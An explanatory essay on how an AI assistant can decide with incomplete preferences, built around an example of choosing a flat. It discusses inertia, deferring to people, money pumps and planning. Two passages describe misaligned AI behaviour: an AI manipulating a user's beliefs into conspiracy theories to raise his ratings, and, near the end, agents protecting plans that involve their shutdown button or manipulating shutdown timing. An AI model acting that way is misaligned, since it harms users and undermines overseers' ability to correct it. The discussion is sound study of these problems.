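Developers can spare people some of these questions by having a language model answer them from a description of what the person wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single utility function could account for the answers, using six language models and examples involving flights, apartments and hotels.

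They asked for the most that a person would pay for an item. They also described two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. If a model estimates that someone would pay at most $1,500 a month for one apartment and $1,200 for another, it should also estimate that, at equal rents, the second would have to become $300 cheaper for the person to be indifferent.

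The answers showed large and persistent inconsistencies, particularly between the two kinds of question. Averaging repeated answers removes random variation but not this kind of disagreement. An agent that turned such answers into constraints might find that no utility function satisfied them all. If it asked only one kind of question, it might never detect the inconsistency.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports much more consistency in a different test. The researchers asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four subject areas. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each area and used it to predict other choices, which they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average. The models chose for themselves rather than on behalf of a person, and they picked an outcome without saying how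 many dollars better it was. A model can make such choices consistently even if the dollar amounts it gives are inconsistent.

Comparison questions therefore look safer than requests for dollar amounts when an agent has to rely on a language model. But the model's answers could all reflect the same wrong weight, in which case they would be consistent enough to pass both tests and still be inaccurate.

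### A true utility function outside U

A regret of zero guarantees the best option only if U contains the person's true utility function. Suppose the person wants to live near family and have a short commute, but hates moving so much that they would rather keep their current lease than rent either flat. No weighted average of u1 and u2 includes this dislike. The assistant asks "A or B?", the person truthfully answers "A", and the assistant calculates a regret of zero and signs the lease for A.

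Asking "A or N?" would have prevented this mistake, but every weight above 1/3 ranks A over N, so the program would have no reason to ask. Questions are most useful for reducing regret when the functions in U give different answers. A question to which they all give the same answer can still test whether U is right. If the person chooses N over A, no function in U fits both of their answers, which shows that U has left something out.

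An assistant should therefore ask a few questions whose answers it expects to predict, especially before a decision that is hard to reverse. The ten random questions in the heart-transplant study served this purpose. Their results support the weighted sum as an approximation, but they can't show whether the wrong predictions came from careless answers, a poor model, or participants who had no settled ranking.

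### When the person has no ranking

Suppose the person would accept any weight w from 0.3 to 0.45, but the assistant insists on an answer to every question. It asks five questions, each of which halves the range of w, and ends with an interval about 0.03 wide, although the person's own range is 0.15 wide. The extra precision comes from whichever weights the person happened to use when forced to choose.

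For a single choice of home, this does little harm. Each answer fits some weight that the person accepts, so in this example the final interval always contains at least one such weight. If regret reaches zero, the chosen option is best at that weight. But it can do harm later if the assistant keeps the narrow interval as a fact about the person. With an interval from 0.344 to 0.375, which ranks A above B, the assistant might never again suggest a home like B, although the person would have been equally willing to live there.

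Letting people decline to choose avoids this, but the agent has to interpret the answer correctly. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating "I don't know" as a sign that the two utilities are close. Regan and Boutilier suggest the same for "I'm not sure", and the heart-transplant program treats "too close to call" this way. This is reasonable if the options are nearly equal, but not if the person is torn between two very different ones.

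Suppose a person accepts any weight w from 0.2 to 0.5 and cannot choose between A and B. With a margin of 0.9, the assistant would conclude that w lies between 0.283 and 0.383, and then that the person prefers the improved version of A, worth (13, 1), to B. But at a weight of 0.2, B is worth 4.8 and the improved A only 3.4, so the person may still be unable to choose.

A safer interpretation of "I can't rank these" is that the person accepts weights on both sides of 1/3. The assistant then removes nothing from U and stops asking about that pair, but it can still ask other questions. The person who accepts weights from 0.3 to 0.45 prefers A to N, so w is above 1/4, and prefers B to N, so w is below 1/2. These two answers reduce the minimax regret from 6 to 1.5. They also rule out N, the present lease, because both flats are better at every weight between 1/4 and 1/2.

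The agent should also stop when no question that the person can answer would reduce regret further, even if regret is still above τ. For example, if τ is 1, a regret of 1.5 is still too high, but only a question about A and B can settle which flat to rent, and the person has already said that they cannot answer it. The agent should then stop with both flats still under consideration.

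## When a rule tells the agent to do nothing

If an assistant stops asking questions while two flats are still on its list, the present lease (N) continues. E-admissibility can lead to this outcome even though it rejects N, because it permits both the flat near work (A) and the flat near family (B), and a program with no further instructions rents neither. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a similar gap in orthodox decision theory, which treats people with incomplete preferences as irrational and so gives them no advice.

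An assistant may also keep the lease on purpose. Maximin selects it because it has the best worst case. Another rule, inertia, keeps the default option unless an alternative is better under every function in U, and no alternative to the lease is.

These three assistants behave identically when the lease is the default. The differences appear when something else happens by default:

| Default option | Home under maximin | Home under inertia | Home if the assistant has only the list "A or B" |
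|---|---|---|---|
| N: present lease | N | N | N |
| A: flat near work | N | A | A |
| B: flat near family | N | B | B |
| D: dearer lease | N | N | D |

Maximin always ends with N, even if the assistant has to act to get it. Inertia gives up the default only when another option dominates it, as N dominates the more expensive lease (D). The bare list gives the worst result because it can leave the person with D, which all the rules reject. This happens because of a gap in the program, not caution, and a designer can fix it by adding a way to pick from the list.

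### Keeping the status quo

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) considers people who know what they want but not how likely events are. They have a set of probabilities and prefer one gamble to another if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. Bewley's inertia assumption is that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it.

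The same assumption also applies when utilities are unknown. A is better than the lease only when w is above 1/4, and B only when w is below 1/2. Since w could be anywhere from 0 to 1, neither flat is better than the lease for every possible w, so the assistant keeps the lease, even though the lease is not best under any function in U. If A were the default, the assistant would keep A with the same information about the person, because the lease is better than A only when w is below 1/4, and B only when w is below 1/3.

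The wider U is, the harder it is to leave the default. Suppose the assistant thinks that w is around 0.4 and allows for different amounts of error:

| Range of w | Flats better than the lease throughout | Result under inertia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.45 | A and B | Rent A, which also dominates B |
| 0.28 to 0.52 | A | Rent A |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | None | Keep the lease |

Adding functions to U can never help an option pass this test, so an assistant that admits to more uncertainty does less. Karni and Vierø (2021) propose measures of how incomplete a preference order is and use a simple portfolio problem to illustrate how greater incompleteness affects behaviour.

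Inertia also does not always determine which alternative to choose. If w lies between 0.3 and 0.45, both flats dominate the lease, but neither dominates the other. In the simplest version of Bewley's model, each choice becomes the new status quo, so an assistant would rent whichever flat it heard about first and then refuse the other.

#### Whether inertia is rational

Bewley treats inertia as an added assumption, not a requirement of rationality. He writes that choosing something incomparable to the starting point would be equally rational. He makes the assumption because choices between incomparable options would otherwise be arbitrary, and because it helps explain behavior, such as why people who disagree about the future rarely bet with each other. In his model, two people bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is higher than the other's highest.

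This is a reason to think people show inertia, but a weaker reason to build inertia into an assistant, whose job is to serve the person rather than imitate them.

In *Rational status quo*, Wang and Gilboa (2019) explain keeping the current choice differently. Their decision maker considers several theories, one of which is that the current choice is best, and keeps that choice as long as that theory beats every alternative. An assistant could defend keeping A this way, since A is best whenever w is above 1/3, but it could not defend keeping the lease, which isn't best at any value of w.

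#### Refusing each half of a good package

Bewley's status quo is a plan, which may differ from what happens if nobody acts. If the person had already arranged to move into A next month, inertia would favour the move, even if the assistant had to sign papers to complete it.

Sticking to a plan can leave the agent worse off if the plan ignored an option that might come up, even an unlikely one. In Bewley's example, a person will earn either 3 or 5 in a later period and thinks the chance of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. They have to decide how much to borrow now, and there is a small chance that someone will later offer them insurance against the lower income. If they ignore this possibility, they can reasonably borrow 2. When the offer comes, they turn it down, because the insurance is not worth its price if the chance of the lower income is only 1/6. Yet a plan to borrow slightly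 more and buy a little insurance if offered would have been better at every probability in the range.

The housing assistant can make the same mistake. Suppose that it could rent A for four months and B for the other eight, that utility builds up evenly over the year, and that moving costs nothing.

| Change from keeping the lease all year | Under u1 | Under u2 |
|---|---|---|
| A for four months | +3 | −1 |
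| B for eight months | −2 | +2 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

An assistant that considers these moves one at a time refuses both, but if it considers them together it accepts both, because the package is better than the lease at every w. A sensible assistant would therefore apply inertia to whole plans rather than to each offer as it arrives.

An assistant using inertia can also choose a lottery between the flats, since a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B is worth 4 at every w. Inertia has an advantage over maximin if the draw selects B and the assistant treats B as the new status quo. The lease does not dominate B, so the assistant goes through with the move, whereas an assistant that applied maximin again would go back to the lease.

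### When the person's wants may change

An agent's actions can change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents such a person by a set of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could reach. In one of its examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate this −100 now, but +100 once he believed them. If the system plans more than two steps ahead and maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

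Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases. One of their own, ParetoUD, has two requirements:

- Unambiguous desirability: under every reachable reward function, the policy's expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing.
- Pareto efficiency: no other policy that meets the first requirement is better under one reward function and at least as good under all the others.

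ParetoUD is slightly less strict than inertia. At w = 1, the present lease with a spare room, worth (3, 4), is only as good as the lease without one, so an assistant that follows Bewley's definition of preference has no reason to switch. ParetoUD accepts the spare room because it makes the lease better under some functions and worse under none.

Even so, in one comparison ParetoUD does nothing in three of the four examples. It leaves Bob alone. It does not encourage Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. It does not nudge a tired person to train, although they would favour the nudges once they had more energy. In the fourth example, it shows news instead of clickbait.

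Carroll and colleagues consider this the objective's main weakness, because in many settings doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. But they point out that each of the other seven objectives can produce a policy that is worse than doing nothing according to at least one of the person's reward functions. They conclude that designers must either accept a system that favours inaction or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. If no action passes the test, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

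The test is cautious partly because it counts the reward function from every state of mind the system could bring about, even if it never does. Suppose Bob would hate articles debunking conspiracy theories if he believed the theories. The test could then stop the system from showing him those articles now, even though he may never come to believe the theories. A more persuasive system can bring about more states of mind, so it faces a stricter test. This helps limit manipulation, but it is a strange way to respect what Bob wants.

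### The case for leaving things alone

Many people think it is worse to harm someone without their approval than to fail to benefit them. If the assistant rents A and the person cares only about family, their utility falls from 3 to 0, and they can fairly complain that they never agreed to the move. If the assistant keeps the lease, they are no worse off than they would be without an assistant.

This argument works only if harm counts for much more than benefit. Suppose every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over all cases, moving from the lease to A brings 3.375 points of benefit and 0.375 points of harm. The assistant would prefer the lease to A only if it gave a point of harm more than nine times the weight of a point of benefit. That may be reasonable for serious harms, but inertia sets no limit on the ratio, so the assistant would refuse A even if the possible benefit were enormous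 and the possible harm trivial.

People can also correct some mistakes later, and staying put often keeps their options open. Suppose the lease runs from month to month, both flats stay available, and the person will choose the best home for the rest of the year when they return. They lose at most 0.75 points for each month they wait, a twelfth of the lease's maximum regret of 9, whereas they could lose 6 by signing a year's contract for A. By this measure, waiting is safer than signing if they will be back in less than eight months.

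This second argument supports keeping options open, and doing nothing is only one way to do that. If the contract for A let the tenant leave after a month, renting A could be as easy to undo as keeping the lease.

### The case against

Doing nothing also has consequences, and sometimes it favors one preference over another. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore this and help her order fast food. If the assistant does nothing, it follows her earlier request instead of her later one.

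Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane's autopilot, which can be switched off safely because a qualified pilot is there to take over. Where there is no such person, they want the surrounding system to be able to enter a safe state. An agent should therefore not assume that doing nothing is safe unless someone has made sure that it is.

The default may also be irreversible. If other tenants take both flats while the assistant waits, the person could lose the full 9 points, more than they could lose by renting A. If the present lease ended, doing nothing could leave the person without a home. Inertia would then require the assistant to act, since every available home is better than none under both functions, but it would permit even the more expensive lease.

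Somebody usually chose the default, and not always in the person's interest. Suppose the landlord withdraws the old terms and makes the lease renew automatically at a higher rent. Neither flat is better than the more expensive lease at every w, so an assistant that follows inertia lets it renew. The landlord could keep raising the rent until the lease was worth only 0.1 under both functions, and the assistant would still let it renew, because either flat might be worth 0. Maximin has the same weakness here.

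A designer could instead use the last terms the person agreed to as the benchmark. This stops the landlord from setting the standard, but once the old lease is gone, no home on the menu is better than that lease at every w. The renewal and the flats all fail the test, so the assistant needs another rule.

For some systems, it is unclear what counts as doing nothing. A news feed, for example, has to show its stories in some order. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and recommend more caution about influence where it is especially hard. That is sensible advice for the designer, but it does not establish which behavior to use as the inaction benchmark.

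### Handing the decision back

If the assistant can reach the person, it can let them decide. Benavoli and colleagues analyse this option in a game that builds on earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A machine has learned something about a person's utilities from their past choices, and recommends a new option in place of the status quo. It has three possible actions:

- Act: carry out the new option immediately.
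- Do nothing: leave the status quo in place.
- Defer: let the person either allow the new option or switch the machine off, which keeps the status quo.

With one utility function, the benefit of deferring is easy to calculate. Suppose every w is equally likely and the assistant recommends A in place of the lease. Acting is worth 6 on average and doing nothing is worth 3. Deferring is worth 6.375 if the person makes no mistakes, because they keep the lease in the quarter of cases where w is below 1/4. Deferring is therefore worthwhile if the time and trouble it causes the person amount to less than 0.375 points.

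The person's mistakes reduce this benefit. If the person picked the wrong home one time in ten, regardless of the stakes, deferring would be worth 6, the same as acting. Benavoli and colleagues instead assume that people are more likely to confuse options that are close in utility, so their mistakes tend to lose less utility.

A machine that is certain of the person's utilities gains nothing by deferring. Benavoli and colleagues show that if sending messages lowers the machine's payoff, such a machine never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the machine for contacting them. But messages may also take up the person's time, and changing the machine's payoffs can't prevent that.

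#### Deferring to someone with several utility functions

Benavoli and colleagues then give the person several utility functions. The machine can now compare its actions only by dominance, and the person keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. They find four cases:

| Does the person make mistakes? | Is the machine uncertain about the utilities? | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Is never dominated |
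| Yes | No | Is always dominated |
| No | Yes | Is never dominated |
| Yes | Yes | May or may not be optimal |

They add that these results hold where one option is strictly better than the other. In all other cases the machine remains undecided and takes no action.

Suppose the more expensive lease (D) is the status quo and the machine recommends N. N is better under both functions, so the results apply. If the machine knows that N is better and the person makes a mistake 5% of the time, deferring is worth 2.95 under each function and acting is worth 3, so deferring is dominated.

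The results do not cover a choice between N and A. Suppose N is the status quo, and the person judges by both u1 and u2 and makes no mistakes. If the machine defers, the person keeps the lease, since A is not better under both functions. Deferring and doing nothing are both worth (3, 3), while acting is worth (12, 0), so no option dominates. An undecided machine does nothing, so the lease continues.

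Allowing for incomplete preferences therefore removes a reason for the machine to avoid supervision, but it does not give the machine a reason to defer in the hardest cases. Benavoli and colleagues still expect machines to defer more often when they have several utilities to learn, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one and leave the machine more uncertain.

#### When deferring helps

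Deferring is most useful when the person knows something that the assistant doesn't, makes few mistakes, and can answer while the options are still available. Someone with a settled weight of 0.4 can answer "A or N?" quickly, which saves the assistant from guessing.

Letting the person decide can still be worthwhile if they have no ranking. The assistant will not discover which home is better, but the person may come to prefer one by thinking it over, and they have more right than the assistant to make an arbitrary choice about their own life. Real people often choose between options they have not ranked, but the person in the game by Benavoli and colleagues cannot, because in that model they must keep the status quo unless the new option is better.

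Deferring also takes time, and the default stays in place until the person answers. If no answer comes before the deadline, the assistant faces the same options as before and has to choose without the person's help. A designer who relies on deferring should therefore decide what the assistant will do if nobody replies.

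## Picking among permitted options, once and repeatedly

If nobody replies in time, an assistant using E-admissibility still has the flat near work (A) and the flat near family (B) on its list, and one using maximality also has the present lease (N). Either assistant needs a further instruction to choose one. Critics of these rules object that any such instruction is arbitrary because it does not come from the person's preferences. If the assistant takes the first home on the list, the choice depends on whoever ordered the list, perhaps a letting agent with a flat to fill. If it uses a hidden weight of 1/2, it always rents the flat near work, and the person may wrongly think the choice reflects their preferences.

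How much the pick matters depends on why the assistant has no ranking. Someone who accepts any weight w from 0.3 to 0.45 has little reason to object to either flat, since each is best at some weight they accept. But if they have a settled weight of 0.1 that the assistant doesn't know, B is worth 5.4 to them and A only 1.2, so picking A leaves them 4.2 points worse off.

### Settling a single choice

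| Way of choosing between A and B | Original units | u2 multiplied by 3 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher worst value | Tie at 0 | Tie at 0 | The functions share a zero and a unit |
| Best over a longer range of w | A (2/3 against 1/3) | B (0.6 against 0.4) | Equal stretches of w count equally |
| Higher midpoint between worst and best value | A (6 against 3) | B (9 against 6) | The functions share a unit, and both ends count equally |
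| Coin | Either | Either | The person accepts a lottery |
| The person chooses | Either | Either | They can reply in time |

The first method is Levi's appeal to security, which applies maximin to the E-admissible options only. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) mention a similar combination in research on scoring forecasts, in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*. Levi's method cannot select the lease, because the lease is not E-admissible. But it also fails to choose among the remaining options here, and like maximin it depends on where the designer puts the zero of each utility scale. Adding 1 to every option's utility under u2 would make the assistant rent A, and subtracting 1 would make it rent B.

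The choice also depends on the menu, as it does under E-admissibility alone. When only one flat is available, the security criterion selects the lease, but when both are available, the assistant has to move.

#### How much of the set supports an option

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin measure an option's support by the size of the set of probabilities for which it is best. Their optimistic measure is the greatest distance between two points in that set, and their pessimistic measure is the size of the largest cube of a certain kind that fits inside it. A long, thin set therefore scores high on the first and low on the second. In the housing example, w takes the place of the probability, and A is best when w is between 1/3 and 1, so A has twice as much support as B.

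Similar options can split this support. Suppose there are three flats near work, worth (12, 0), (11.8, 0.6) and (11.6, 0.8). The first and second are each best over 0.25 of the range, and the third over 0.19. B is best over the remaining 0.31, so the assistant rents B, though it would have rented any of the three if the other two had not been on the market.

The same paper introduces a criterion between maximality and E-admissibility. It permits an option that beats different rivals at different probabilities, provided that those probabilities are no more than ε apart. The lease does at least as well as A only when the weight w is at most 1/4, and at least as well as B only when w is at least 1/2. If distance is measured in w, the lease is therefore permitted only if ε is at least 1/4. A designer can use ε to set how much inconsistency to tolerate in the case for an option, but the criterion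 doesn't help choose between A and B.

#### Tossing a coin

A coin flip is harder to exploit than a list, and it doesn't give the impression that the choice reflects the person's values. Shao (2025) argues in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* that it also has a psychological benefit that other ways of choosing arbitrarily lack. This benefit gives people a reason to flip coins for their own decisions. An assistant choosing for someone else needs a different reason, such as fairness between two partners, and has to consider whether the person would object to a lottery.

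#### Degrees of justification

A 2026 proposal makes comparisons a matter of degree, so that one option can be more justified than another even if neither dominates. In the earlier choice between the lease and a flat worth 1,200 under u1 and 2.9 under u2, maximality permits both because the flat is 0.1 worse under u2. A small change in the evidence that raised the 2.9 to 3.1 would make maximality forbid the lease, but raising the 1,200 to a million would not. A graded comparison would strongly favour the flat whether it was worth 2.9 or 3.1 under u2.

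One simple version compares the midpoints of the options' ranges of value. With two extreme functions, this is the same as giving each a weight of 1/2. One critic pointed out that with three, it can violate independence. Suppose one flat is worth 2, 0 and 0 under the three functions, and another is worth 0, 1 and 1. The midpoints are 1 and 0.5, so the first flat ranks higher. Now suppose the person will also get a garden worth 0, 0 and 2, whichever flat they live in. The totals are 2, 0 and 2 for the first flat and 0, 1 and 3 for the second. The midpoints are now 1 and 1.5, so the second ranks higher. The proposal's defender replies that such reversals occur only where maximality gives no ranking, and that other graded measures may avoid them.

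Another critic objects that membership in U shows only that a function fits the evidence. If so, a function near the edge is no less credible than one in the middle, and the midpoints and lengths of ranges mean nothing. The defender answers that the edges of U are usually vague, which suggests that plausibility fades gradually. That seems right for many real cases, but a designer who can say how plausibility fades has something close to a prior, and might do better to state it and average over U. A third critic accepts degrees of plausibility but doubts that they help when the endpoints are very vague, since the degrees may then be too vague to favour either option.

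### The money pump

Picks that are each acceptable can add up to a bad result. Suppose the assistant holds the present lease, swaps it for the flat near work, and later swaps that flat for the dearer lease (D). The person ends up with 2 points instead of 3 under every function in U. Decision theorists call such a sequence a money pump, because someone could charge a little for each swap. The argument against incomplete preferences has five premises:

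1. The person prefers N to D, and A is incomparable to both.
2. An agent may choose either of two incomparable options.
3. The agent judges each swap by comparing only the two options in front of it, ignoring earlier and later offers.
4. Someone could offer A for N, and then D for A.
5. A rational agent's preferences never permit it to end up with something worse, under every function, than an option it could have kept.

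Premises 1 to 4 imply that the agent may end with D, which conflicts with premise 5. The critic concludes that a rational agent does not have preferences like those in premise 1.

Taking A makes sense only if w is at least 1/4, and giving it up for D makes sense only if w is at most 1/6. Some weights justify each swap, but no single weight justifies both.

One way out is to weaken premise 5. The agent's preferences allow the loss but do not compel it, since the agent could have refused either swap. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls a money pump "forcing" if the agent's preferences compel the loss, and "non-forcing" if they only allow it. He proves that, under certainty, no forcing pump works against an agent that follows Strong Maximality, the philosopher Richard Bradley's stricter version of maximality, provided the agent's preferences contain no cycle that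 includes a strict preference. This holds even if the agent never looks ahead. But if the assistant does make both swaps, the person still loses a point under every utility function, even though the assistant could have avoided it.

Premise 3 is easier to reject. An agent can remember its earlier choices and plan for later ones without having a complete ranking.

### Remembering and planning

As a repair, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that the agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When the assistant gives up N for A, it records that it turned down N. It must then refuse D, because N is better than D under every function. It may still keep A, accept B, or go back to N.

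This repair needs a reliable record. If another program takes over and has information only about the current home, it may accept D. The record can also go out of date if the person's preferences change after the first swap, since an old refusal of N may no longer be a good reason to refuse D.

Looking back is not always enough. Suppose the assistant starts with D and can swap it for A, then swap A for N. A cautious assistant might refuse the first swap because A could be worse than D. It has not broken the rule, since it has turned down nothing better than D, but it keeps D when it could have had N. Elga (2010) raised a related puzzle about agents with imprecise probabilities who face a sequence of decisions, and concluded that people should not have imprecise degrees of belief. Sud (2013) shows that an acceptable decision rule gives the intuitive answer in Elga's case, but constructs a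 more elaborate sequence that is harder to handle.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adds planning. At each point, the agent:

1. lists the plans still open to it;
2. drops every plan that is worse than another, and any that it ranks equally with a dropped one;
3. among those left, drops any plan that was worse than another of them from an earlier point of view.

If the assistant starts with D, it can end up with D, A or N. It rejects the plan to keep D because N is better, so it must take A, and can then keep A or go on to N. If it starts with N and foresees both offers in the original pump, it rejects the plan that ends with D and can choose either N or A.

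Petersen proves that if an agent knows which choices are coming, follows this rule and reconsiders its plans at each choice, it never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have reached. The result extends to uncertain events, as long as their probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from the last choice doesn't need that condition, but the third step matters for it, because Petersen shows that the first two alone do not guarantee a good result.

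### Whether the gaps disappear

An agent that avoids every bad sequence might gradually start to behave as though it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling, meaning that the set of permissible options shrinks as the agent makes repeated choices. He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows its possible future choices, because the agent could have chosen any plan that was acceptable at the start, and choosing one doesn't show that the others were worse. This part of his case is a conceptual argument rather than a theorem.

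Trammelling can happen when an unforeseen offer arrives. Suppose the assistant gives up N for A, thinking the choice is final, and is then unexpectedly offered D, which is worse than N but incomparable to A. Petersen extends the rule so that the agent never picks something worse than an option it knew it could have had. The assistant must therefore keep A. An observer who saw this happen repeatedly might conclude that the person preferred A to D.

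Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. If the options can be sorted into classes so that two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same class, the agent's choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. In the housing example, the two leases form one class, and A and B each form their own. However many surprises occur, the assistant never has to favour one of N, A and B over the others, though it may have to favour A over D. Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and that its decisions involve no chance events.

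The sorting is not always possible. Suppose we add a flat worth (13, 2.5), which is better than both A and D, although A and D are incomparable with each other. The new flat would have to share a class with each of them, so the sorting fails and the limit does not apply. This will often happen in realistic menus with many options.

### The case for committing to a complete ranking

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) suggests treating an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that acts only when all its members agree. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such a committee would do better if its members agreed in advance to complete the group's preferences.

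In the housing example, the committee has one member with u1 and one with u2. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the committee holds D and someone offers A. In the second, it holds A and someone offers N.

| Holding D, offered A | Holding A, offered N | Average under u1 | Average under u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep D | Keep A | 7 | 1 |
| Take A | Keep A | 12 | 0 |
| Keep D | Take N | 2.5 | 2.5 |
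| Take A | Take N | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The family member vetoes the first swap and the commute member vetoes the second, so the committee gets (7, 1). If each gives up one veto, they get (7.5, 1.5), which both prefer. The chance of ending with A stays at one half, but the other half now goes to N instead of D. If the second situation were twice as likely as the first, the members could agree to take N only half the time, which would again keep the chance of A unchanged.

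Wentworth and Lorell claim that a gain of this kind is available whenever one option is better than another and both are incomparable to a third. In their view, only preferences that a utility function can represent are stable, because an agent with any other preferences has a reason to change them.

#### Replies

Thornley objects that the loss comes from one decision rule, under which the committee looks only at the current offer and refuses it if any member would lose. Petersen gives the same diagnosis. An agent that compares whole plans rejects the first row of the table, because the last row is better under both functions, and may then choose any of the other three. It avoids the loss without committing to one ranking, so the claim that only a utility maximiser can avoid dominated plans is false in this example.

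Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and list several weaknesses. The committee members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the agreement. They also need to agree on how likely each offer is. Suppose they give up both vetoes because they expect even chances, but the chances are really 10% and 90%. The agreement then gives (3.9, 2.7) where the vetoes would have given (11, 0.2), a loss of 7.1 for the commute member. The benefits of the agreement may also be too small to justify making and enforcing it.

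In the discussion below Petersen's article, Wentworth argued that once the agent has chosen a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences, so the trammelling has simply happened at the start. The table partly supports him. The second plan is best when w is above 1/4, the third when w is below 1/6, and the fourth when w is in between, so an observer who saw the agent carry out any one of these plans could explain its behaviour with a single weight.

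Petersen replies that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same menu again, and that no complete ranking predicts this. Suppose an observer sees it choose sometimes N and sometimes A, and concludes that it is indifferent. The observer would then expect it always to choose an improved lease worth (3.1, 3.1) over A, but the agent may still choose A.

The two sides largely agree about what the agent will do but disagree about what counts as completing its preferences. The difference hardly matters for someone who needs one home this year, but it matters more for the problem that started the dispute, which is how to build capable AI agents that neither resist nor seek being shut down. Thornley proposes giving an agent no preference between courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times, so that it has no reason to use resources on pressing or blocking the button. Wentworth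 worries that an agent that picks a plan at the start will then protect that plan, including any part that involves the button. Petersen replies that Thornley adds further requirements on how the agent picks, and that Dynamic Strong Maximality only has to keep several options permissible.

Another critic gives an example similar to the housing table. An agent has a 90% chance of a good opportunity and a 10% chance of a poor one, and by default it shuts itself down half the time in either case. It can do better by always shutting down after the poor opportunity and shutting down 44.4% of the time after the good one. The overall chance of shutdown is still 50%, but the agent is never active after the poor opportunity. It can make this gain without committing to a complete ranking, but it does so by manipulating shutdown. Avoiding dominated plans can therefore undermine the behaviour that the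 preference gaps were meant to protect.

### Rules that reject their own picks

Choices can also conflict even when the agent will make only one of them. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) consider an agent that does not yet know which menu it will face. A picking strategy specifies what the agent would choose from each possible menu, and the agent can apply its decision rule to these strategies as it would to other options.

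Suppose there is a 40% chance that only A and N will be available, and a 60% chance that only B and N will be. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit choosing either available home in each case.

| Pick from A and N | Pick from B and N | Average under u1 | Average under u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| A | N | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| N | B | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| N | N | 3 | 3 |
| Fair coin | Fair coin | 3.9 | 3.3 |

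The first strategy is better than both keeping the lease on each menu and tossing a coin on each menu, whichever function is correct. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore rule out the latter two strategies, even though they would permit each pick on its own.

The general result is easy to derive for E-admissibility. Under any one function, the best strategy picks the best option from every menu, so a strategy can be best under some function only if that function supports all its picks, except on menus that have no chance of coming up. Maximality is less strict, but Pettigrew and colleagues show that it gives the same verdict if the agent has precise probabilities spread over a wide enough range of menus. The result also covers an agent that doesn't know which permitted option it will pick, if it gives each a positive probability.

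Maximin does worse. Applied to each menu separately, it selects N, which guarantees 3. Applied to strategies, it selects the first row, which guarantees 3.6, over the only strategy that matches its choices from the menus. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore call it self-undermining. This result depends on how likely each menu is. If the menu of A and N had only a 10% chance of coming up, choosing N from both menus would have the best worst case, so maximin would select the strategy that matches its own choices.

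An earlier draft, Pettigrew's *On choosing how to choose* (2023), explains why this should count against a rule. If a rule correctly identifies which choices are permissible, it must be permissible to use it, so a rule that forbids its own use cannot be correct. Pettigrew thinks this is a stronger objection than a money pump, which shows only that a rule performs badly in one sequence of choices, not overall. The draft claimed that nearly all rules for imprecise probabilities undermine themselves. The 2025 paper makes a weaker claim about maximality and E-admissibility, since each rule permits some of the strategies that comply with it.

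A defender of maximin can reply that a strategy is a hedge across menus, and that the hedge is worthless once the agent knows which menu it has. If the menu is B and N, the agent gains nothing from the chance that it could have been A and N. This reply is reasonable for an agent that always learns the menu before choosing, but much less convincing for a designer, who has to write the rule before knowing which menus any user will face.

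#### Choosing one weight and keeping it

These results suggest that an assistant should choose one weight and use it for every menu. With w = 0.4, it picks A over N, B over N, and A over B. It also refuses to swap A for D, so the money pump fails. Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how this differs from a permissive version of expected utility theory, which lets an agent adopt any of several functions but requires it to follow the one it adopts.

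One difference is what the agent has to believe. The philosopher Sarah Moss suggests that people with imprecise beliefs must identify with one precise belief when they act. Lennertz argues in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* that this means accepting a claim about probabilities, which is different from believing it. A lawyer can similarly accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial without being convinced of it.

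An assistant can treat a weight the same way. It acts as though w were 0.4 but still stores the full set U, so it can ask useful questions when the person returns and drop the weight if their answers rule it out. But 0.4 is arbitrary, and a badly chosen weight will bias every decision in the same direction. The assistant should therefore tell the person which weight it used and that it assumed this weight itself.
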